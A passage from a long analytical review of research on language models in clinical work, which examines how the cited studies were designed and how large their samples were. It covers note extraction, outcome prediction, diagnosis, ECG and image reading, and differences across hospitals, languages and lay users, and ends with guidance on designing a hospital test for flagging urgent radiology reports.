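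The scores for each type of information suggest that poor reading is only part of the problem. Five of the six models scored 0.00 on people's names, yet four of those five scored between 0.61 and 0.90 on times of day. A model that can pick out a time can surely recognise a name, so its answers probably did not match the format or definition that the scoring required. Mistral Small, the sixth model, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.84 on names and 0.11 on dates. A few examples in the prompt might have fixed some of this, but every model had F1 scores below 0.10 on telephone numbers and addresses.

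The 400 letters from cancer patients were a harder test because the model had to recognise side effects of immune therapy, and the best F1 score was 0.35. Even this hospital study used small samples for the remaining tasks: 40 letters for summaries, 20 for translation, 14 for patient-friendly letters and 10 neurology cases for diagnosis and treatment. Doctors found no invented content in Mistral Small's 20 translated letters, but with so few letters, the true share with invented content could be as high as 16%. On the ten neurology cases, no model satisfied the doctors on any criterion.

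### Predicting what happens to patients

Predicting an outcome requires learning which features of a patient's current record are associated with later events. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, found that general-purpose models performed poorly. It used a set of tests called ReMedE, built from 668,331 notes at NYU Langone Health in New York. From a discharge note, the model had to predict readmission within 30 days. From an admission note, it had to predict death in hospital, length of stay, a score for the burden of chronic illness, and whether the insurer would refuse to pay. All the test notes came from 2024, after the training notes were written.

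The team compared 14 models, including its own Lang1, which was trained on the hospital's notes and web text, then on labelled examples of each task. The table shows the AUROC for five of them.

| Model | Training on the hospital's labels | Average of five tasks | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.595 | 0.494 to 0.698 |
| DeepSeek R1 | none | 0.725 | 0.604 to 0.942 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | fine-tuned | 0.724 | 0.644 to 0.788 |
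| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, 70 billion | fine-tuned | 0.805 | 0.704 to 0.915 |
| Lang1, 1 billion | fine-tuned | 0.852 | 0.767 to 0.959 |

DeepSeek R1 was the best zero-shot model. Its high score came from predicting deaths, where it was only 1.7 points behind Lang1. On the other four tasks it scored between 0.604 and 0.711, averaging 0.67 compared with about 0.83 for Lang1. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death appear throughout the medical literature, so they are common in a general model's training data. Another task was predicting insurance denials, and little published text explains which patients a New York insurer will refuse to pay for.

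Training on clinical text alone did not teach Lang1 to predict these outcomes. The team repeatedly tested it without any labelled examples as it trained on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of clinical text, and its predictions stayed close to guessing throughout. They became useful only after fine-tuning on labelled outcomes. The fine-tuned models used only the first 512 tokens of each note, so the low zero-shot scores cannot mean that these outcomes are simply unpredictable from the notes.

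Jiang and colleagues built Lang1 and recommend that hospitals build such models, so they have an interest in the result. Two of their choices probably made the general models look weaker than they are. The first was how they estimated GPT-4o's probabilities, which they could not see directly. They asked each question ten times and used the share of each answer as its probability. This allowed only 11 risk values, so many patients tied. Suppose GPT-4o's probability of death is 10% for one patient and 2% for another. With the exact probabilities, it would always rank the two correctly. With ten answers for each patient, it would earn only about 75% of the credit, because both patients would often get no "yes". For rare outcomes such as death, which occurred in about 2% of stays, this could lower GPT-4o's score considerably.

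The other choice affects DeepSeek R1, which was designed to reason before answering. The team seems to have scored it on the probabilities it gave to the answer options, without letting it reason first. Neither choice is likely to explain a gap of 15 points, but a fair test of a current model would avoid both. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and R1 from January 2025, so hospitals could buy much better models by the time the paper appeared in March 2026.

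*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports more favourable results for zero-shot models. Its latest tests, run in April 2025, used data from MIMIC-IV patients. They compared zero-shot models with trained versions of BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model, on written notes, and with conventional trained prediction models on structured data such as laboratory values. The figures are the best AUROC in each group of models.

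| | Notes, death | Notes, readmission | Structured data, death | Structured data, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, plain prompt | 0.976 | 0.876 | 0.781 | 0.667 |
| Longer, optimised prompt | not tested | not tested | 0.860 | 0.739 |
| Trained on 10 patients | not tested | not tested | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| Trained on 8,750 patients | 0.915 | 0.760 | 0.943 | 0.825 |

Zhu and colleagues have good grounds to conclude that trained models remain ahead of zero-shot models on structured data when there is plenty of it. Their conclusion that zero-shot models now "decisively outperform" fine-tuned BERT models on notes needs more caution, because the test set had only 200 patients, of whom 17 died and 53 counted as readmitted.

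The mortality result has a more serious problem, because the notes were discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay and which normally record whether the patient died. Predicting death from such a note is mostly a matter of extracting the recorded outcome. That would explain why Gemma 3, with only four billion parameters, scored 0.966. The BERT models took in at most 512 tokens of each summary, while the general models took in up to 8,192, so their input was much more likely to include the sentence recording the outcome. The New York result for DeepSeek R1 (0.942) is far better evidence that a zero-shot model can predict deaths, since it used notes from the start of the stay.

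Readmission comes after the discharge summary, so it looks like a fairer test. But the prompt defined the outcome as readmission or death within 30 days of discharge, and the 53 positive cases may include the 17 patients who died in hospital. A model that gave those 17 the highest risk, and ranked the other 36 with an AUROC of 0.82, would score

> (17 × 1 + 36 × 0.82) / 53 = 0.88

which is almost exactly what the best model scored. A model that reasoned that a dead patient cannot come back, and gave the 17 the lowest risk, would score (17 × 0 + 36 × 0.82) / 53, or 0.56. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.582 on this task, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, scored 0.873. The explanation is a guess, but it fits both figures, and it would mean that the real skill at predicting readmission is closer to 0.82 than to 0.88.

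On structured data, Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the best zero-shot models beat conventional models trained on ten patients, but this happened only with the optimised prompt, which added units and normal ranges and seems also to have included a worked example. With the plain prompt, the best general model did worse than these conventional models on both outcomes. The general models also made large errors in predicting length of stay. In a second dataset, of Covid patients in Wuhan, the average stay was 7.1 days, and GPT-4o's estimates with the plain prompt were wrong by an average of 14.6 days, compared with 2.1 days for the best trained model.

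*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with conventional models on three datasets, covering deaths from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer and the type of acute leukaemia. The study varied the number of labelled patients from 10 to 50 and always tested on 400 others. The language models received the labelled patients as examples in the prompt, so this is a few-shot test.

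With ten labelled patients, the language models had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.94, about the level that conventional models reached with 50. Their advantage was clear with 10 patients in all three datasets and with 20 in two of them. This is what one would expect, since ten sepsis patients include only one or two deaths and a conventional model has almost nothing to learn from. The language model already knows that a high lactate level is a bad sign. When Bigan and Dufour replaced the names of the measurements with codes and rescaled the values, the advantage disappeared, which is strong evidence that it came from medical knowledge. (Both work for TinyPred, a company whose name suggests an interest in prediction from small datasets, but they chose datasets published after the models' training data ended, which rules out memorised answers.)

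The models' stated probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so they needed recalibration, as in the earlier examples. Otherwise, the results of the three studies are fairly consistent. A general-purpose model with no training examples predicts about as well as a model trained on a few dozen labelled patients, and better when medical texts discuss the outcome at length. Models trained on several thousand labelled patients predict better than any general-purpose model tested so far, although the gap is small for death in hospital.

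### Diagnosing and advising

Diagnosis depends on the kind of knowledge that textbooks contain, and results on real patients are much better for this task. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 30 April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues combined several sets of vignettes with a test on real emergency patients in Boston. They used OpenAI's o1-preview for the vignettes and its successor, o1, for the emergency cases, though press reports usually name the model as o1-preview.

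The 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* describes the emergency test. The team chose 79 patients at random and took the unedited text of their records at three points: on arrival, after the first doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians marked the lists without knowing who had written them, and for more than 80% of the lists they could not tell whether the author was human. The table shows how often the lists contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

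| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

In the 76 cases of the published version, o1 found the diagnosis on arrival 67.1% of the time and the two physicians 50.0% and 55.3%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The Wilson interval around o1's score runs from 56% to 77%, and its lead over the better physician was nine patients. By an exact McNemar test, that lead is statistically significant only if there were at most 17 cases where one was right and the other wrong. In the preprint, the lead on admission was three patients. With only two physicians and one hospital, the safe conclusion is that o1 was at least about as good as these doctors at this task.

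That result is still important because it held on messy records rather than tidy cases. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, makes this point in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), describing the study as a check that the models' diagnostic performance is more than an artefact of vignettes. Rodman adds that using such a model does not by itself improve care.

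The vignettes had suggested a bigger advantage. On five cases about treatment decisions, o1-preview scored 49 percentage points higher than physicians using their usual reference works (interval 32 to 66). On six unpublished diagnostic cases, it scored 20 points higher, though the interval just included zero. Its successor's lead on real patients was between 4 and 19 points. The tasks differ, so these results don't measure how much vignettes overstate the advantage, but it would have been unwise to expect a 49-point lead on the ward. The preprint describes performance as "superhuman" in every experiment, a word the *Science* title omits. The description is too strong for the six diagnostic cases and for a further test on estimating probabilities, where o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4.

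All the emergency patients in the study were admitted to hospital, since its third stage was admission. The study therefore provides no evidence about the many patients who go home, and GPT-4-turbo had failed at recognising such patients in San Francisco. Diagnosing a disease is a different task from deciding whom to admit, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors spend much of their effort on the admission decision. The physicians in the study also worked only from text, without seeing or examining the patient.

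Doctors also ask models for advice. A *Nature Medicine* paper of June 2026 compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products made for clinicians. It tested them on licensing exam questions, open-ended health conversations and real queries from physicians. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), the general models did better in all three evaluations, and on the real queries the specialist tools did about as well as the AI summaries above Google's search results.

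EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the best general model on exam questions, Gemini, scored 97.4%, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On the open-ended conversations, the three general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, and the two medical tools scored between 61.3% and 62.6%.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), had already reported the finding, using 1,000 items and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer of the first version accepted that the general models' high scores might be "directionally correct" but saw fundamental flaws in the design and conclusions. The real queries are the most relevant of the three evaluations, because exam questions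 and public conversation sets may have been in the models' training data. Even so, a doctor has already put each query into words, so a good answer does not show that the model would have noticed the problem in a patient's record.

Several people worked on both this comparison and the New York study. The two results are compatible, although they seem to support opposite conclusions about general-purpose models. Neither product had learned from a particular hospital's labelled outcomes, so the comparison shows only that a product marketed as medical doesn't necessarily give better answers. Lang1 gained its advantage by learning from hundreds of thousands of past patients whose outcomes were known.

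### Interpreting images and ECGs

For images and ECGs, the ideal evidence would be an encouraging small study followed by a large one that tested the same model on the same task. No such pair seems to exist yet for models from 2025 and 2026, so it is not known whether good results from small image tests hold on larger datasets.

The closest evidence is a comparison on fairly large public image collections. In *MedGemma vs GPT-4*, Prottasha and Rafi (2025) tested GPT-4o zero-shot on six sets of images: skin lesions, brain scans, mammograms, children's chest X-rays, kidney scans and electrocardiograms (ECGs). They compared it with MedGemma, Google's small medical model, after fine-tuning MedGemma on 70% of each collection. The test sets held between 585 and 2,250 images. GPT-4o averaged 69.6% and MedGemma 80.4%, and the two models' intervals did not overlap on any of the six sets.

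GPT-4o's scores are less impressive when compared with always giving the most common answer. It scored 69.9% on chest X-rays, but 73% of the X-rays in the whole collection show pneumonia, so answering "pneumonia" every time would have scored higher if the test set had the same mix. On skin lesions, GPT-4o scored 69.4%, while answering "ordinary mole" every time would have scored 67%. The prompt contained little more than a request to classify the image and a list of the possible answers.

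MedGemma, the trained model, scored 79.3% on the ECG task and GPT-4o scored 67.7%, but a flaw in the test favours MedGemma. A standard ECG records the heart from 12 angles, called leads. Prottasha and Rafi cut 929 ECGs into 11,148 single-lead pictures before dividing the pictures between training and testing, so leads from one patient could end up in both sets. If they divided the pictures at random, the chance that none of the other 11 leads of a test picture was in the training set is 0.3¹¹, or about two in a million. MedGemma would then have seen part of nearly every ECG on which it was tested. Prottasha and Rafi warn of this problem in more general terms.

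The leak may have mattered less than feared, because the 11.7-point gap on ECGs was similar to the gaps of 9.3 to 11.8 points on the five collections that kept each patient's images together. But a single lead is a poor basis for diagnosing a heart attack, which may show in some leads and not in others, so neither score is much evidence of how well the models would read a complete ECG. GPT-4o's scores were also surprisingly even, between 67% and 72% on six very different tasks with two to seven possible answers, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. GPT-4o was more than a year old when the paper appeared.

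### Local training or better models?

The poor results on large datasets may mean that some tasks need training on local examples, however good the general model is. Or the models tested may have been too weak, and newer ones will do well without such training. Whether a hospital should start labelling its records now or wait for newer models depends on which explanation it believes.

The results on diagnosis mostly support the second reading, most clearly the newer models' results on abdominal pain. On the 70 published conferences that Kanjee and colleagues had used, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The readmission results from the 300 discharge summaries also support it, since accuracy rose from 41% at best to more than 70% when the models could reason. None of these models had been trained on the hospital's patients.

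Coding and extraction fit the first reading better. On the same 300 summaries, o3 gave the right billing codes for 45% of patients and Llama 3.1 for 43%, so the reasoning that helped with readmission added little here. In *BRIDGE*, the zero-shot score rose by one point between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas giving the older model five examples raised its score by almost 12 points. Flash is the smaller and cheaper line, so this comparison somewhat understates a year's progress. If a model lacks knowledge of the labelling rules, more intelligence won't supply it, but a page of instructions or a few examples might, and full training may be unnecessary.

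It is unclear whether a better general model would still need labelled local data to predict outcomes such as readmission and insurance denial. Such data helped Lang1 enormously, but they may not need to be local. On patients from Boston, a version of Lang1 fine-tuned on New York readmissions did only 1.2 points worse than one fine-tuned in Boston. Most of what the New York version had learned was evidently about readmission in general, which a sufficiently good general-purpose model might have learned already. That seems much less likely for insurance denial, which depends on the practices of particular companies.

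None of the general-purpose models in these outcome studies is newer than the spring of 2025. Testing a current model on the New York notes, with time to reason and its probabilities properly measured, would largely show why the older models scored as they did. If it scored 0.80 on readmission without any examples, the older models were too weak. If it stayed near 0.70 but scored well above that after training on a few hundred labelled patients, the task needs training.

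## Different hospitals, languages, users and model versions

The lung-clot model was right for 71% of the 4,000 patients in the hospital's test, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation among that hospital's patients. Accuracy may differ at another hospital, where the patients, notes, coding rules and treatment habits are different. It may also differ if a patient is typing instead of a doctor, or if the company has replaced the model.

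Suppose the model's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ. One hospital tests n patients and gets a score of p. The gap between that score and the true accuracy at a second hospital has a standard deviation of

> √( 2τ² + p(1 − p)/n )

The first term counts τ² twice because both hospitals differ from the average, and the second term is the sampling error of the one test. If p is 80% and τ is 5 points, the result is 8.1 points with 100 patients and 7.1 points with 10,000. Testing a hundred times as many patients barely reduces the result because the first term stays the same. Estimating τ requires tests at more hospitals.

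### One prompt at several hospitals

In *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports*, Bhatt, Warner and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's accuracy varied across three hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, extracted six facts from reports on procedures to open narrowed heart arteries. These facts, such as the number of stents, decide whether a procedure counts as complex. The prompt was the same for all three hospitals and included counting rules and examples, so the test was not strictly zero-shot. Accuracy was 83.9% overall but ranged from 75.6% at one hospital to 88.2% at another.

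Prevalence cannot explain the spread, since between 21.5% and 22.2% of the procedures were complex at every hospital. The notes differed much more, with median lengths from 495 to 863 words and wording that was more similar within hospitals than between them. Writing habits are therefore a plausible cause, although the study did not isolate them. Accuracy varied only from 95.5% to 100% on the easier question of whether the report described such a procedure at all.

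A large spread in accuracy between hospitals can also be misleading. Meditron-7B, a small medical model, scored 59.6%, 20.9% and 39.3% on that easier question at the three hospitals. It answered yes to 90% of all the reports, so its accuracy probably just followed the share of reports that described the procedure, and it may have been equally useless at all three hospitals.

In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo with one zero-shot prompt to identify patients who had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility, where resistant bacteria are common. They tested the prompt on a random sample of patients from 12 University of Maryland hospitals and a random sample of intensive-care patients at Johns Hopkins. They then revised the prompt to address the errors in Maryland and tested the new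 version at Hopkins.

| | Maryland | Hopkins | Hopkins, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,017 | 1,067 | 1,067 |
| Prevalence by human review | 7.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Specificity | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 78% | 40% | 52% |

If sensitivity and specificity had been the same as at Maryland, the lower prevalence at Hopkins would have reduced the positive predictive value from 78% to about 67%. It fell further, to 40%, because false alarms rose from about 2% to about 7% of the patients who had not lived in a facility.

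Many of those false alarms were probably correct answers. With the revised prompt, 41 remained at Hopkins. When the team reread those notes, it found that the human reviewer had been wrong in 35. Counting those 35 answers as correct would raise the positive predictive value from 52% to 93%. With two further corrections among the model's apparent misses, prevalence at Hopkins would rise to 7.6%, almost the same as in Maryland. Goodman and colleagues left their published figures unchanged because they had reread only the notes on which the model and the reviewer disagreed. Still, much of the apparent difference between the two hospital systems seems to have come from the human reviewers. The hospital systems also ran different versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so the patients, the reviewers and the model all differed between them.

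In one of the model's two misses in Maryland, the note called a facility by an informal name. A general-purpose model may not recognise a name that local staff would, but a hospital could list its local names in the prompt.

The way a hospital codes its records can change a score even more. Maryland's records have a field for where each patient came from, but it listed a facility for only 25 of the 76 patients who had lived in one, and for five others whose notes did not confirm it. If the team had used this field as the reference standard, at most 30 of the model's 95 positive answers would have counted as correct, or 32% instead of 78%. A hospital that filled in the field carefully would have reported a much higher score for the same model.

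Treatment practice also affects which answers count as correct when the reference standard is what the doctors did. Suppose one hospital admits every patient over 80 with pneumonia and another sends the milder cases home. "Admit" would be correct for a mild case at the first hospital and wrong for the same case at the second. Recalibration to local rates can correct the average predicted risk, but it cannot determine which patients should be admitted.

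Model rankings may carry over to new datasets better than scores do. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a test of clinical consultations, 11 models ranked in largely the same order on three further datasets, although one set of scores ranged from 2.08 to 3.02 on the original data and from 1.44 to 2.91 on one of the others. But adapting the prompt can change the order. *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) tested prompts for liver MRI reports at a second Chinese hospital. With the unchanged zero-shot prompt, Kimi-K2 scored 0.615 and DeepSeek-V3 0.651. After the team adapted the terminology and added examples, Kimi-K2 scored highest.

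In one respect, a zero-shot model should transfer better to new hospitals than a fine-tuned one, because it has not learned the habits of a single hospital. Doctors at a sleep centre in Bern, for example, often describe a patient's risk factors together instead of listing them as separate diagnoses. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports that a model fine-tuned on the centre's records had an F1 score of 0.92 there and 0.88 on discharge summaries from Boston. Tuning a zero-shot model's prompt on one hospital's cases could give it a similar advantage there, but the improvement may also carry over to other hospitals. The prompt revised in Maryland raised accuracy at Hopkins from 93% to 96%.

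### Notes in other languages

*The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes* (Menezes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that GPT-4 did worse in languages other than English, although it presumably learned mostly from English text. Eight university hospitals in four countries each supplied seven notes. GPT-4 read every note in its original language and answered 14 questions in English, for example about the patient's age and the reason for admission. Two doctors from the hospital that supplied the note said whether they agreed with each answer. Both agreed with 79% of the 784 answers. The last two rows of the table come from subtracting the published totals.

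| Hospitals | Language | Both doctors agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia (1) | Spanish | 86 of 98 (88%) |
| Italy (1) | Italian | 82 of 98 (84%) |
| Singapore (1) | English | 88 of 98 (90%) |
| United States (5) | English | 366 of 490 (75%) |

Language is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences in GPT-4's results. Agreement was lower in English overall (77%) than in Spanish and Italian, but it was highest in Singapore, where the notes were in English. The American hospitals differ from the rest.

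The doctors may account for some of that difference. Each pair marked only its own hospital's notes, after seeing GPT-4's answers, so a lenient pair would raise GPT-4's score at that hospital. In Singapore, the two doctors compared their responses before submitting them and never disagreed. Elsewhere, the doctors disagreed on 12% of the answers, and those answers did not count as agreement with GPT-4.

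Each hospital also removed identifying details in its own way, and GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognise the placeholders left behind. This problem would not arise with original records, because it comes from how the notes were prepared for the study.

Each hospital's 98 answers also concern only seven patients. If the correlation between answers about the same patient is even 0.1, the 98 answers are equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the interval for Spanish runs from 75% to 95%. The study is decent evidence that GPT-4 could read Spanish and Italian notes, but not that it read them better than English ones.

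The task seems to matter more than the language, at least for widely used languages. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* also used Spanish records from Colombia, and its zero-shot results were poor to moderate. On 300 German imaging reports, the models in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* were about as good as people at recording which organs had metastases, but worse at classifying the response to treatment. (*BRIDGE*, by Wu and colleagues, is unusual in covering nine languages.)

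A small study's result can also hold in a second language. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* used 579 pathology reports in English and German and broadly confirmed the high accuracy that an earlier team had found for GPT-4 on 100 English and 21 German reports.

Two 2026 studies by Ali, Li and colleagues, *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis* and *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, cover languages with less written material online. Both used about 135,000 orthopaedic notes that doctors in Pakistan wrote in English, Hindi or Punjabi. Three small open-weight models with seven billion parameters each had to assign every note to one of six categories, such as spinal, hip or unknown. The table shows their zero-shot accuracy at natural prevalence.

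| | English | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 65.5% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Zephyr | 58.3% | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| Mistral | 53.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Same answer for every note | 53.9% (hip) | 53.9% (hip) | 56.4% (spinal) |

DeepSeek did about ten points worse in Punjabi than in English, but the patients differed too. Most of the English and Hindi notes concerned hips, while most of the Punjabi notes concerned spines. In every language, Mistral did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer.

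A balanced sample with 1,000 notes per category in each language should have separated the effect of language from that of the mix of illnesses. On that sample, DeepSeek scored 25.6% in English, 31.4% in Hindi and 22.3% in Punjabi, but these figures are hard to trust. Its average sensitivity across the English categories was 26% on the balanced sample and 69% on the full set. The two figures should have been close, because the balanced sample was drawn from the full set and prevalence does not affect this average.

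The results for the team's own fine-tuned model raise a similar doubt, because it scored 87.9% on the full held-out test but 71.5% on 5,000 notes chosen at random from it, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The studies are therefore weak evidence about Hindi and Punjabi. Ali and colleagues warn against extending their zero-shot findings to language models in general, and much larger models may well do better.

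### The person typing

In all these tests, researchers gave the model a complete note. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem. The Oxford-led randomised study had 1,298 participants in the UK and used ten invented scenarios, one of them a lung clot. Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used their usual sources at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

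When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

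The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, mainly because users had not given them full details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete message. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. If the man with the new knee asked only whether stress could cause breathlessness, his message would leave out his operation and his swollen calf.

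The second loss came after the model replied. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right, so they chose among the suggestions little better than at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

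The fall from 95% to below 35% probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any one of its conditions was on the doctors' list. This favours longer answers, and a model working alone can easily list more conditions than a person does. The level of care had only one right answer, so it is a fairer comparison. On that measure, the average loss was at least 12 points, and the loss for Llama 3 was not statistically significant.

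Tests without human participants did not predict the problem. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients' choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

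The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model that asks for missing facts could prevent much of the first loss. Medical training may not prevent the second loss. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### When the model changes

A hospital can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but a company can change or withdraw a proprietary one. Claude 4.0 Sonnet was no longer available when *AIPatient Arena* tested its models on new datasets, so nobody can check whether its result would have held. Changes are harder to notice when the model keeps the same name. One such change in the summer of 2023 nearly halved GPT-4's score on a set of case narratives. The version that Menezes and colleagues used also lacked a seed, a setting that helps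 make random output repeatable.

On some tasks, open-weight models are as accurate as proprietary ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* compared 13 models on notes from 100 patients at a lung clinic. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 97.5%, its proprietary o1 scored 97.3%, and three specialist doctors averaged 96.2%.

Newer models often do better on the same test, so a newer model may not repeat an older one's failures. *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy*, a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT extracted details from lung cancer CT reports with 84.0% accuracy and GPT-4 with 98.6%. The share of reports extracted correctly rose from 67% to 96%.

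The abdominal pain test from Boston allows a comparison over a longer period. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (November 2026) reports scores for recent models on two tests of the same kind. The table shows them beside two of the 2024 results.

| Model | Year of test | Everything supplied | Model requests tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 2024 | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 2024 | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 2026 | 82.0% | 51.3% |
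| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2026 | 87.4% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2026 | 90.4% | 83.6% |

Judging by their confidence intervals, the 2026 scores with everything supplied are based on about 2,400 cases, the size of the original test. The patients are therefore probably the same, though the scoring may differ. The 2026 scores in the last column come from a new, broader set of 10,000 cases in 19 diagnostic categories, so they are not directly comparable with the 2024 scores.

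With everything supplied, even the two-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 2B did better than the much larger models of 2024. The best scores now cluster around 89%, roughly the level of the hospital doctors and of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so this version of the test may have little room to show further improvement.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 6 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite when the models had to request tests, but only 1.3 points higher when everything was supplied. Flash Lite is a smaller line, so the two models differ in size as well as age. The old finding that models do much worse when they must request tests no longer seems to hold for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it may still hold for very small models.

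An update can also make a model that recommended too many admissions recommend too few, as the emergency department studies in San Francisco and Greece suggest. This can mislead a department that had learned to discount the model's excessive caution.

### Reading a GPT-4 result in December 2026

A score for GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest, because hospitals can choose from several newer generations of models. Some of its errors are very weak evidence about current models. In nine answers in the three-language study, for example, GPT-4 gave the patient's age correctly but reasoned illogically about the age range. In one of them, it placed a 63-year-old outside the range of 18 to 65.

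A flaw in a test's design remains after a new model version makes the old score out of date. For example, a balanced test set will overstate the positive predictive value on an ordinary ward, whichever model is tested. Maryland's admission field would miss two thirds of the patients from long-term care even if a model read the notes perfectly.

Other findings depend on both the study design and the model. The Oxford-led study shows that a model can lose much of its accuracy when ordinary people use it, and that exam questions may not reveal the loss. Measuring the loss with a current model requires a new test with human users.

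## Designing a test whose result carries over

Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to read every radiology report as soon as the radiologist signs it. The model should flag urgent findings, such as a lung clot or bleeding in the brain, so that someone can call the ward immediately. The hospital produces 300 reports a day, and about 5% contain an urgent finding.

Kanzawa, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Role of GPT-4 and GPT-4o*, tested a similar task on 100 chest X-rays from a public collection, 50 abnormal and 50 normal. A radiologist who did not know the study's purpose wrote a report on each X-ray and decided, by criteria set in advance, which cases needed further assessment. Each model was then run on all the reports five times. The fixed criteria and repeated runs were good practice. But the test could not show how many false alarms a hospital should expect,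 because half the X-rays were abnormal, or how the models would perform given the habits of 20 different radiologists, because one person supplied both the reports and the right answers.

### Before the test begins

The team first writes down what the model's answer will change. In this example, radiologists still telephone about urgent findings and the model's flag is a backup, so the hospital can accept some misses. If the flag replaced those calls, a missed finding could lead to a patient's death. The hospital decides that the model must find at least 85% of urgent reports and raise no more than 20 false alarms a day. A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would flag about 28 reports a day, half of them false alarms. The team also lists the findings that count as urgent, since radiologists may disagree about some, such as a very small collapsed area of lung.

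Next the team uses 200 reports from the previous year to choose the model and write the prompt. Half of these can be urgent, so that the team sees enough errors of each kind to learn from. The artificial balance does no harm because nobody will quote the score on these reports. No patient should appear in both these reports and the test, because the report on a follow-up scan often repeats the previous one. The team then records the exact model version, prompt, temperature and rule for unusable answers, and changes none of them until the test is over.

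The team tests the model on every report from whole days, including the short and confusing ones. Ten days spread over three months, with some weekends, are better than ten days in a row because they cover more radiologists and kinds of shift.

The test text must also match what the model would receive in use. A radiologist may end an urgent report by noting that the ward was telephoned at 14:10, and a model could flag the report from that sentence alone. If the live system will process reports before anyone makes the call, the team has to remove such sentences from the test.

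### How many reports the test needs

The usual margin-of-error formula gives the number of urgent reports, and dividing by the prevalence gives the total. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, combine the two steps:

> reports needed = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (standard error² × prevalence)

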